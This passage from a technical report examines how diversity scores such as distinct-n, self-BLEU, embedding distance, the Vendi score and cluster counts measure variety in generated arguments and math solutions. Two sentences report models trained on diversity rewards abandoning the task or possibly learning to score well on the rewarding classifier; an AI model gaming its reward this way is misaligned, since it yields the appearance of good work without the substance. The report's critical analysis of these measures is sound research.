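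This is a reasonable way to summarise a debate, where a reader wants the replies to a point listed next to it, but it is less suitable for counting arguments. Misra and colleagues also treat the statement that guns exist only to kill as similar to an argument that adds a conclusion about who should own them, because readers can supply the conclusion themselves. Their labels can therefore be used to test whether an embedding recognises a recurring point, but not whether it distinguishes two ways of reasoning from that point.

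### Five answers or one answer five times

Tevet and Berant designed a test of diversity scores in which writers tried to keep wording varied while content changed. Crowd workers received the start of a story, a Reddit comment or the first three words of a line from a film. Each worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then chose one and reworded it five times without changing its content. This produced 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low for each type of prompt.

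A good score should be higher for the sets with five different contents. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set. Since there are only two kinds, a score that separated them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.87 if no two sets had the same score. The human figures come from other workers, and ten of them rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5.

| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completed film lines |
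|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, averaged over n from 1 to 5 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mean distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Sentence-BERT, which embeds whole sentences, did much better than distinct-n on all three tasks. With the best possible cut-off between high and low diversity, distinct-n sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, Sentence-BERT 79% to 90%, and the human raters 81% to 95%. Guessing would give 50%. BERTScore, which also uses a neural network but compares sentences through the embeddings of their words, did worse than Sentence-BERT, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.59.

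Distinct-n did better than chance partly because sets with different content usually also use different words. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant collected a larger sample of 6,000 sets and selected half of them. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40 with similar scores, and drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each group. In the resulting subset, the correlation between distinct-n and content diversity was almost exactly zero. Sentence-BERT's correlation was still 0.53 to 0.73, so its distances contained information about content that distinct-n did not capture. On a sample of 200 sets per task from the subset, the correlations were 0.70 to 0.84 for human raters and 0.60 to 0.75 for Sentence-BERT.

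The same study made a language model's text more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. At a low temperature, four of five endings to a story about a neighbour's fire were "It was a fire." At a high temperature, the endings included "It turned out to be a mechanic." Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form and has less effect on content.

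The gap between people and distinct-n is weak evidence for this conclusion, because it nearly disappeared when raters compared two sets directly instead of scoring one at a time. Their choices then correlated with the difference in temperature at 0.87 to 0.89, about the same as distinct-n's 0.86 to 0.91. The two experiments together give better evidence. For the film lines, distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.91 but with content diversity at only 0.33. Someone who raises the temperature to get more varied arguments can therefore expect distinct-n to rise even if no new arguments appear.

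Averaging similarity over pairs can lose information about a set of responses, even when people judge the pairs. Tevet and Berant asked some raters to judge the similarity of every pair of responses in a set, then averaged the judgements. For replies to comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.74 with temperature, compared with 0.81 when raters judged each set as a whole. Pairwise rating was also about three times as expensive.

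### Commonsense sentences and shuffled words

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) repeated the comparison with generated sentences and twelve scores. Three language models wrote sets of four sentences, each using a given list of everyday words such as "dog", "park" and "couple". In some sets, the researchers replaced one or two sentences with paraphrases of the others. They also made deliberately bad sets from illogical sentences, sentences with shuffled nouns, and sentences with all their words in random order.

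OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set five times on a scale from 1 to 5. A diversity score counted as correct on a pair of sets if it ranked them in the same order as GPT-4o's average ratings. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings and never compared a good set with a bad one. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five trained annotators judged 70 pairs of good sets. They agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average, but only moderately with one another.

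| Score | All pairs | Good sentences | Illogical or shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to 3-grams | 48–53% | 67–74% | 28–40% |
| Distinct-4 | 62–69% | 56–62% | 66–79% |
| Mean embedding distance | 72–80% | 72–74% | 70–87% |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the sentences. Over all pairs, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o about half the time, which is chance level, while the embedding score agreed about three-quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend content-based scores (those that use embeddings) for commonsense generation.

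The low accuracy of self-BLEU comes mainly from the bad sentences. Shuffling the words breaks up nearly all the word sequences that sentences share, so the set scores as more diverse. On Zhang and colleagues' reversed self-BLEU scale, where higher means more diverse, ordinary sets averaged 79.5 out of 100 and fully shuffled sets averaged 96.8. Distinct-4 rose from 93.0 to 99.9. The embedding score hardly changed for shuffled words, going from 26.8 to 27.6, but it rose to 42.0 for sentences that were fluent but illogical.

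The results for good sentences are more relevant here because language models now write fluent arguments, and on these sentences the two scores perform much more similarly. On good sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU was correct for 73.5% of pairs and the embedding score for 72.3%. The embedding score led by about 3 points on sentences from a second model and by 8 on those from a third. The paraphrases in these sets kept many of the original words, so they also lowered self-BLEU's diversity value from 79.5 to between 63 and 73, an effect A2 would not have had.

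The scores were even closer in accuracy on ComVE, a dataset in which a model explains why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense. These explanations are the closest thing in the study to arguments because each gives a reason. Self-BLEU was correct for 77.3% of pairs and mean embedding distance for 76.4%. On a third dataset, with sentences relating two concepts, the embedding score was correct more often, at 66.6% compared with 59.7% for Self-BLEU.

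The near tie on ComVE may be partly due to how GPT-4o rated the sets. Zhang and colleagues defined diversity for the ratings as both little repetition of words and differences in content. A score that measured only content would disagree with that standard whenever a set varied in wording but not in content, or the reverse. This could favor word-based scores, but the study doesn't show by how much.

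The study also shows how the final calculation can distort good comparisons. Chamfer distance, which averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, was among the most accurate scores overall. It averaged 20.1 for ordinary sets. For sets of two sentences and one paraphrase of each, it fell to 3.1 because every sentence had a close neighbour. It averaged 9.5 for sets of one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence, even though these sets also contain only two distinct meanings. A thousand texts giving 500 arguments twice each would score close to zero if the embeddings placed every paraphrase next to its original.

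### What the two experiments leave out

Both experiments use short texts, mostly single sentences without separate premises and conclusions. Different content in such texts can mean a different topic, opinion or mood. One of the high-diversity sets from Tevet and Berant answers a question about what someone missed with "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" These replies clearly differ in content, but none is an argument. A score could distinguish this set from five versions of "not much" and still fail to distinguish A1 from A5.

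The experiments also compare clear extremes, such as sets with either five contents or one in Tevet and Berant's main test. Someone testing generated arguments needs to know whether a score can distinguish 30 arguments from 40, or a new inference pattern from a new illustration. Neither experiment keeps the topic and conclusion fixed while varying the inference pattern, which is how A1 and A5 differ. Other researchers have tested the same scores on mathematical solutions. Some try to avoid the problem by building embeddings from premises and conclusions, as Heldring and Torres do in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026).

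A similar test for arguments would be fairly easy to build. Writers could produce five arguments for one conclusion from different premises, five that draw on a shared fact but use different inference patterns, and five paraphrases of a single argument. The sampling method that made distinct-n uninformative could then balance the wording. The test would also need to balance topic, since an embedding could otherwise pass just because one argument mentions bacteria and another mentions dogs.

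### The case for simple scores

The strongest practical reason to keep these scores is that they are cheaper than human ratings. Tevet and Berant paid $360 for human ratings of 200 sets, and judging every pair of responses cost $1,120 with only five responses per set. A thousand arguments have 499,500 pairs. A short program can compute distinct-n for all of them almost instantly, and an embedding model processes each text only once before a computer compares the resulting lists of numbers.

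Word-overlap scores are also repeatable. The same texts and settings always give the same result, and anyone can trace it back to particular words. Ratings from a language model are harder to trust. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second in 87% of cases, though they had randomized the order, so they switched to rating each set separately. Mean embedding distance is repeatable too, as long as whoever reports the score names the embedding model.

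These scores also do well at detecting repetition, which is why many researchers adopted them. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) describes how language models of the time often produced dull, repetitive stories and dialogues. Verbatim repetition is easy to detect by counting words. Three copies of A1 have a distinct-2 of 0.29, a thousand copies have less than 0.001, and in both cases self-BLEU is 1 and the mean embedding distance is 0. All of these measures would therefore detect a model that gives the same text for every prompt.

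A high score is much less informative, because thoroughly paraphrasing a single argument can produce one. A low score also needs checking, since it may come from a shared template. The scores are most useful for removing copies before counting the arguments by another method, but the result still depends on the cut-off. For example, a filter that deleted every text sharing at least 70% of A1's word pairs would remove A4, which gives a new reason, and keep A2, which does not.

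## Vendi scores and cluster counts

The Vendi score and cluster counts look more useful than an average distance between texts because both give a number of items, such as 3.5 different texts in a set of six. An average distance of 0.3 cannot be converted into a number of arguments. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted their score from ecology, where researchers measure the effective number of species in a habitat.

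### From similarities to an effective number

The calculation has five steps, shown here for A1 and its paraphrase A2. Suppose an embedding model gives the two texts a similarity of 0.7. This figure is illustrative, as are all similarities assigned to the six arguments below, except where the text describes a calculation.

1. Arrange the similarities in a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each text. Every text has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the rows are (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1).
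2. Divide every entry by the number of texts. The rows become (0.5, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.5).
3. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix. They show how the set's content divides among independent directions, and they add up to 1. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which here gives 0.85 and 0.15.
4. Calculate the entropy by multiplying each eigenvalue by its natural logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign. Entropy is 0 when one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and highest when all are equal. Here it is 0.42.
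5. Take the exponential, e to the power of 0.42, which is 1.53.

> Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of texts

The exponential turns the entropy into a number of items. Ten identical texts score 1, and ten texts with no similarity to one another score 10. A set with twice as many completely different texts gets twice the score, so ratios between scores are meaningful.

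The Vendi score can also detect repetition that average dissimilarity misses. Friedman and Dieng compared 2,500 molecules from each of several generative models. One model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi score. Most of its molecules had little in common, which kept the average high, but the model had also produced clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

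### The similarity function decides

The formula uses only the similarities, so if they reflect wording rather than reasoning, the score will too. A1 and A4 give different reasons in nearly the same words, and an embedding model might give them a similarity of 0.9. Their Vendi score would then be 1.22, lower than the 1.53 for A1 and its paraphrase. The correct scores are 2 for A1 and A4 and 1 for A1 and its paraphrase.

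The similarities in this example can be computed from the word pairs counted earlier instead of assumed. If each text's word-pair counts are treated as a list of numbers, A1 and A2 have a cosine similarity of 0 and a Vendi score of 2.00, while A1 and A4 have a similarity of 0.73 and a score of 1.49. With this similarity function, a paraphrase such as A2 counts as a completely different item.

Friedman and Dieng used a similar function, based on shared runs of one to four words, to score captions of photographs. Five people had described each photograph, and their captions averaged 4.88 out of a possible 5, which Friedman and Dieng read as almost complete dissimilarity. Much of the variety was probably in the wording, since all five people were describing the same picture, though they may have noticed different things in it.

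The Vendi score also depends on the overall level of similarity. For six texts, it is 2.05 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and 3.86 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Two embedding models could agree on which texts are closest and still give these two scores for the same set, because one assigns higher similarities to every pair. The three scores that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reported for the same dilemmas differed by a similar factor. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems under a single embedding model, which is fairer, but a score of 2.05 still does not mean that the set contains about two arguments.

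Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score highly, so they recommend using a measure of quality alongside the score. In an experiment in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), researchers trained a language model to give answers whose embeddings lay far apart, with no reward for quality. Its Vendi score for ten answers to an open-ended prompt rose to 9.77. Under the same instructions for producing varied answers, it largely stopped answering the questions in seven standard benchmarks, and its accuracy was 10.7%, compared with 56.6% for the model before this training. Another version, which earned the diversity reward only for answers above a quality threshold, had an accuracy of 71.6% but a Vendi score of only 2.69.

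### Rankings that survive a change of embedding

Even if the values depend on the embedding model, the rankings may not. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, a study of systems in which several copies of a language model debate before answering. Copies that read one another's answers tend to converge, so the researchers gave each copy a different style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and showed it only the two answers whose embeddings lay farthest from its own.

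They compared this method with five others on prompts that asked for scientific ideas, and calculated Vendi scores for sets of five answers under five embedding models. The scores varied considerably between embedding models. Answers written without any debate, for example, scored 2.54 under one and 1.66 under another. The rankings of the six methods varied much less. The main model's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the other four, and the new method came first under all five.

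This is good evidence that the new method's lead did not depend on a single embedding model. But it covers only one language model and one kind of prompt, and it does not show that any of the embeddings track reasoning. If all five models place A4 closer to A1 than A2 is, they will all rate the paraphrase pair as more diverse than the pair with different reasons, and their agreement will be perfect. Embedding models could easily share this fault, because standard training often lets them match texts by subject alone. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly describes agreement between the Vendi score and mean embedding distance as "expected rather than independent confirmation" when both use the same similarities.

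The result is also partly circular, because the new method chooses which answers to show by embedding distance and is then scored on embedding distance. This does not explain the whole gain. A variant that showed each copy the two nearest answers still scored 2.75, compared with 2.47 for ordinary debate and 3.04 for the full method, so the styles of thinking probably helped too.

Human judgements would be better evidence than a sixth embedding model. Nguyen and colleagues asked people which of two sets of answers showed more diverse approaches, using 40 prompts with one annotator for each. The annotators chose the new method over ordinary debate for 35 prompts, and the new method had the higher Vendi score for 38. The human choices matched the Vendi scores on 88% of prompts, but about 84% would match even if the two were unrelated, because both favoured the new method so often. The study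 therefore supports the overall preference for the new method much better than it supports using the Vendi score to judge any particular set.

Ten of the study's 40 prompts were essay topics, the part closest to generated arguments. In the main experiment, sets of five argumentative essays by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had average Vendi scores between 1.47 and 2.24, depending on the method. Five essays would score about 2.24 if every pair had a similarity of 0.74, whether they gave one reason or five, so that score doesn't mean the essays contain roughly two lines of argument.

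### Effective numbers in ecology

The Vendi score is easier to interpret when similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that the nonzero eigenvalues then equal the groups' shares of the set. Under the working count, A1, A2 and A3 form one group with half of the texts, and A4, A5 and A6 each form their own group with a sixth. The Vendi score of the six texts is then 3.46, although they contain four arguments.

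The difference comes from the way the score treats uneven shares. Ecologists have a whole family of effective numbers, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order q is:

> Hill number of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 counts every group once, however small. Order 1 is the exponential of the entropy of the group shares, and it equals the Vendi score when similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them. It has to be calculated as a limit because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Higher orders give more weight to large groups, and the infinite order is 1 divided by the largest group's share.

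| Set | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A6, with four arguments | 4 | 3.46 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 texts with 30 arguments in equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 texts with one argument 971 times and 29 others once each | 30 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The bottom two rows show the balanced and lopsided tests from the start of the report, with the balanced one rounded to exactly equal shares. Both contain thirty arguments, but the Vendi score falls from 30 to 1.26 when one argument dominates. The low score is useful to someone drawing texts at random, because nearly every draw will give the same argument. But someone compiling a list of reasons for a model to answer needs to know that there are 30. Reporting orders 0 and 1 together would serve both people.

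Even with perfect similarities, the Vendi score meets only one of the two requirements for a valid score. Together, A1 and A4 score 2. Adding the new argument A5 correctly raises the score to 3, whereas the average distance did not change. But adding the paraphrase A2 to A1 and A4 lowers the score to 1.89, because two of the three texts then make the same argument. The Hill number of order 0 meets both requirements because it is the group count from the perfect judge example.

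Pasarkar and Dieng call order 0 uninformative and recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. In one of their examples, a collection has four kinds of item, one of them rare. Its ordinary Vendi score is only about 3, and lower orders bring the score closer to 4. But lower orders also magnify small differences between texts. With the assumed similarity of 0.7, A1 and its paraphrase score 1.53 at order 1 but 1.93 at order 0.1. At order 0 they would score 2 even if their similarity were 0.99. A low order therefore works only if the similarity function already treats paraphrases as identical.

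### Ways of grouping texts

Cluster counting requires first making this yes-or-no decision about each pair. The simplest method joins texts whose embedding similarity is above a cut-off. For example, A1, A2 and A4 contain two arguments. If A2 and A4 have a similarity of 0.65, a cut-off of 0.8 gives the correct number of groups, two, but it puts A1 with A4 and leaves A2, the paraphrase of A1, alone. Any cut-off low enough to join A1 and A2 will also join A1 and A4. A validation study therefore has to check which texts are grouped together, because the total can be correct when the groups are wrong.

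Another method counts two texts as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. Semantic entropy groups a model's answers this way and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. The exponential of that entropy is the Hill number of order 1, which is 3.46 for A1 to A6 under the working count. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a relaxed version of the equivalence test, in which an LLM judge, a language model instructed to make the comparison, decides whether two outputs are similar in meaning. The researchers applied it to 24 of the 100 outputs for each prompt, which reduces the possible pairs from 4,950 to 276.

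Entailment can be both too strict and too loose for arguments. A strict test would separate A1 from A2, because severe suffering does not always amount to agony. Entailment also compares what texts claim and may ignore which claim supports which. "It rained, so the streets are wet" and "The streets are wet, so it rained" assert the same two facts, so each entails the other, but the first reasons from cause to effect and the second from effect to cause.

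Entailment labels can also be used to train a faster classifier. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, a program labelled two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other, but it read only the first 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. A reason that first appeared in the fourth paragraph of an essay would probably not have affected the label. After the researchers removed uncertain cases and balanced the numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, 5,816 pairs remained for training and testing. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the classifier and no comparison with human judgements. The classifier also works from sentence embeddings, so it cannot use any information about reasoning that the embeddings have lost.

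In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used human labels instead. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with their labels 79% of the time and had an F1 of 0.811. With so few test pairs, the true accuracy could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. The prompts included requests for a riddle or an African capital city, so the figure may not hold for moral arguments.

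The definition itself suits arguments fairly well. After seeing A1, a user collecting reasons would benefit from A4 but not from A2. A user looking for the most persuasive wording might benefit from both A2 and A4, so people applying the definition still have to agree on a purpose.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a new classifier on the same labels to handle longer texts. They trained a separate classifier for mathematical solutions, and it reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. One of their comparisons shows why such classifiers are useful. They trained two of Meta's Llama models with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only quality. The table gives the average number of groups in each model's answers to a *NoveltyBench* prompt, and the distinct-4 of the answers.

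| Model | Groups before | Groups after | Distinct-4 before | Distinct-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.28 | 2.08 | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.95 | 2.31 | 91.7% | 94.6% |

The smaller model's group count fell by about 60%, from 5.28 to 2.08, while its distinct-4 hardly changed. For the larger model, the two scores moved in opposite directions. Even an imperfect classifier is unlikely to produce the smaller model's drop by chance, so the drop seems to reflect a loss of variety that the word counts didn't capture.

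Li and colleagues also used their classifier to reward varied answers during training, and the smaller model then averaged 5.49 groups. This result is weaker evidence of real variety because the classifiers used to reward and score the model were trained on the same labels, so the model may partly have learned to score well on them.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, and two of the trained model's four answers recommend the same brand, Bellroy. One emphasises leather that ages well and slim designs, the other the range of styles and detailed photographs. Li and colleagues call the answers meaningfully distinct because their rationales differ. The four answers name only three shops but may give four sets of reasons, so the count depends on which of these is counted. The reasons in the two Bellroy answers also overlap, since both mention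 a warranty.

### When likeness does not carry over

Judgements about pairs may not sort a set into groups, as the series of ever stronger conclusions showed. The cluster count then depends on the grouping method. Suppose two texts count as alike if they share a conclusion and at least one premise. If the chicken in A3 illustrates the premise about suffering, A1, A2 and A3 are all alike. A1 is also like A4, because both include the premise that taste is not a good reason, and like A5, because both include the premise about suffering. But A4 and A5 share no premise, so they are not alike. A6 has a different conclusion, so it is not like any of the others.

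The number of groups now depends on how the program treats A4 and A5, which are not alike but are linked through A1. Single linkage puts two texts in the same group if a chain of alike pairs connects them, so it gives two groups, A1 to A5 and A6. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to be alike, so it separates A4 from A5 and gives three groups, but A1, A2 and A3 could join either A4 or A5. The working count uses a stricter rule, which requires the same premises, pattern and conclusion, and gives four groups.

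| Rule for likeness | Method of grouping | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion and at least one shared premise | Single linkage | 2 |
| Same conclusion and at least one shared premise | Complete linkage | 3 |
| Same premises, inference pattern and conclusion | Any | 4 |

Single linkage is particularly risky for large sets of generated arguments. One text that argued from both animal suffering and drug-resistant bacteria could put every text about suffering in the same cluster as every text about bacteria. In a set of a thousand texts, a few such texts could merge most of the set. Splitting them into their separate arguments before grouping would help, though it requires deciding which reasons count as independent, as discussed earlier.

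Zhang, Diddee and colleagues use a faster method. Their program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and puts it in the first group that matches. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. This avoids comparing every pair, but with a loose matching rule the count can depend on the order of the answers and on which members are randomly chosen. If the texts arrive in the order A4, A5, A1, A2, A3, A6, the program always finds three groups. If the order starts with A1, A4, A5, then A4 joins A1's group, and the program compares A5 with one of the two at random. A5 matches A1 but not A4, so the final count is equally likely to be two or three.

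Classification errors can also limit the count. Suppose a classifier wrongly matches 10% of pairs of texts that give different arguments, and that its errors are independent. A text with a new argument starts its own group only if the classifier doesn't match it to any existing group, which has a 35% chance of happening when there are ten groups and a 4% chance when there are thirty. The count would nearly stop rising around thirty even if the model kept producing new arguments. An error rate that seems acceptable for single pairs can therefore be far too high for a set of a thousand texts.

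Judgements that do not carry over cause a different problem for the Vendi score. If A1 has a similarity of 1 with both A4 and A5, but A4 and A5 have a similarity of 0, the three eigenvalues are 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. The score is then undefined, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Friedman and Dieng's definition allows only similarity functions that never produce negative eigenvalues, and this condition also applies to any similarity calculated from premises and conclusions. A researcher who wants to use yes-or-no verdicts from an LLM judge must first turn them into consistent groups, which requires choosing a linkage method.

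### Arguments that have not appeared yet

Both scores depend on the number of texts in the set. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises as the sample grows. Cluster counts rise too, because each new text may contain an argument that no earlier text gave. The table shows the average number of arguments a perfect judge would find in random samples from two imaginary models that can each produce thirty arguments.

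| Texts sampled | All 30 arguments equally common | One argument at 97.1%, the other 29 at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 19.3 |

A researcher who took 10 texts from the first model and 100 from the second would still find more arguments in the first, but by a much smaller margin than with equal samples. At 1,000 texts from each model, the second model's sample still lacks about a third of the arguments that model can produce. Comparisons between models therefore need equal sample sizes, and if the texts are grouped correctly, the count from one sample is a minimum for the number of arguments a model can produce.

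Statisticians can estimate what a sample has missed from the arguments that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next text will contain an argument not yet seen:

> chance that the next text gives an unseen argument ≈ number of arguments seen exactly once ÷ number of texts

Under the working count, A4, A5 and A6 each give an argument that appears once, so the estimate is three sixths, or one half. If we leave out one text at a time, the omitted text gives an argument missing from the other five in three of the six cases. The estimate is for the total probability of unseen arguments, not the fraction of all arguments that are unseen, since a few common arguments or hundreds of rare ones could share that probability.

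Ecologists often use an estimator called Chao1 for the total number of species. It compares how many species appear once with how many appear twice, since a sample with many single sightings and few double ones has probably missed a lot. The original formula divides by the number seen twice, which is zero here, so a bias-corrected version is needed:

> Chao1 = number seen + f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1)), where f₁ is the number of arguments seen once and f₂ the number seen twice

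For the six texts, Chao1 is 4 + (3 × 2) ÷ 2, or seven arguments. This only demonstrates the arithmetic, because both estimates assume that the texts are random draws from one source, and A1 to A6 are examples built to differ in particular ways. Six texts are also far too few for a reliable estimate. A seventh would lower Chao1 to 4.5 if it repeated A4's argument and raise it to 11 if it gave a new one.

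The estimate depends just as much on the rule for deciding when two texts count as the same. Counting A3 as a separate argument raises the estimate from seven to eight. Counting conclusions instead of arguments gives two, with no unseen conclusions, because five texts share one conclusion and only one text has the other. Counting every wording as new gives 21.

Larger samples remove most of the instability, but they make the estimate sensitive to grouping errors. Suppose a thousand texts contain thirty common arguments, and a classifier wrongly puts 20 of the texts in groups of their own. The cluster count is then 50. Chao1 counts the 20 stray texts as arguments seen only once and, with no arguments seen exactly twice, estimates a total of 240. Anyone using these estimates should therefore read the texts in single-text groups before trusting the result. In a sample of a thousand, there may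 be only a few dozen to read.

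## Different strategies and different phrasings in mathematical solutions

Mathematics problems keep the topic and conclusion fixed while the reasoning changes, which none of the experiments described so far did. Two correct solutions start from the same facts and reach the same answer, so they can differ only in their intermediate steps and their presentation. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One solution may use the quadratic formula and write out √(25 − 24), a second may use the same formula but go straight to (5 ± 1)/2, and a third may factor the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. A mathematician would count two methods, but a score based on wording or embeddings could treat all three solutions as different.

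*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, is the most direct test of the usual diversity scores on mathematical solutions. They compared five scores with human labels and an LLM judge, then trained models with some of these measures as rewards.

### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, set-up or viewpoint. For example, one solution might use algebra and another geometry. One might define a new function while another substitutes numbers directly, or one might place a triangle on coordinates while another uses its angles and sides.

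To test whether people could apply this definition, Lee and colleagues chose 20 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and four pairs of correct solutions to each. They labelled half of the pairs as sharing an approach. Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields then labelled the pairs, with two people assigned to each pair. The two agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

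Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, got higher agreement, 93.3%, from people who sorted published solutions to 30 competition problems. Their coders listed strategies separately for each problem, because the meaning of a label such as "casework" can vary between problems. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy matches each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes, and another adds up the cases by the colour of the unused cube. Yang and colleagues put solutions with generating functions, an algebraic technique for counting, under the second strategy because the algebra only encodes the same cases. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, someone could reasonably call generating functions a different tool and count three approaches. So the count in mathematics also depends on the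 rule for treating solutions as the same, though the possible strategies are easier to name.

### Shared set-up and harmless rewording

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two solutions use the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real roots an equation has, but their algebra looks different. A third solution uses another mechanism, with notation similar to the second's. Conventional scores wrongly rate the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the second and third. Word overlap gave the same error with A1, its paraphrase A2 and the new argument A4.

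Lee and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. One is shared scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, standard first steps and the format of the answer. To measure it, they found the share of correct solutions that contain each word in a solution, then averaged those shares. The average was 61.2% for the median problem. On problems above the median, distances based on word pairs and on embeddings were much worse at separating different approaches from shared ones. The long run of words that A1 and A4 share, ending in "taste is not a good reason", has the same effect.

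The other cause is paraphrasing that keeps the same approach. Lee and colleagues produced mild rewrites of each solution, which might turn y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, and stronger rewrites that also changed the presentation, for example from wordy to compact. Even after mild rewrites, solutions with the same approach were farther apart than original solutions with different approaches, and the stronger rewrites added little to that distance.

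Deleting boilerplate before scoring would stop it from making different approaches look alike, but paraphrases of the same approach would still look different. Deletion might even make this second problem worse, because chance differences in wording would make up a larger share of the remaining text.

### Telling two approaches from three

People could not label enough solutions for a larger test, so Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into groups. With simple instructions, it made too many groups, separating solutions that differed only in notation or an extra check at the end. In the final instructions, they told it to group solutions together when the same one-sentence explanation of why they work would fit both, and to do the same when in doubt.

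This judge agreed with the human reference on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs that both annotators had labeled the same way, so it must have matched the reference on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. It therefore seems reliable on pairs that people find easy, but the study gives little reason to trust it on hard ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 85% overall, but disagreed with the reference on seven of the 64 pairs.

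The larger test used 469 MATH problems that a small model could solve by at least three distinct approaches. Lee and colleagues drew two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, with one set using one more approach than the other, and checked whether each score was higher for the more varied set. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs of solutions within each set that use different approaches.

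| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set | Different-approach pairs, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4 solutions by one approach | 2 + 2 | 0 or 4 |
| Two approaches or three | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Three approaches or four | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 or 6 |

The five scores were word-pair distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence. They did well at distinguishing a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse when both sets contained several. The pattern was the same with sets of six, with four other embedding models, and with harder problems from OlympiadBench.

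Part of this drop would occur with any score that averages over pairs, because the last two comparisons depend on a single pair out of six, and a small error in the other distances can reverse the ranking. But the scores also made many errors when Lee and colleagues compared single pairs, where there is no averaging. They measured how often a score put two solutions with different approaches farther apart than two with the same approach, and the scores did about as well as in the easiest set comparison. Embedding distance was the least accurate for solutions from each of the three models tested, and word-pair distance was the most accurate for two of them.

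For generated arguments, the harder comparisons matter more, because a large set usually contains several arguments already.

### Reasoning Path Divergence

Reasoning Path Divergence, or RPD, is meant to compare methods instead of wording (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025). A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps that name the method and leave out the particular numbers. Each step gets its own embedding. RPD is the average distance from each step in the shorter summary to the nearest step in the longer one.

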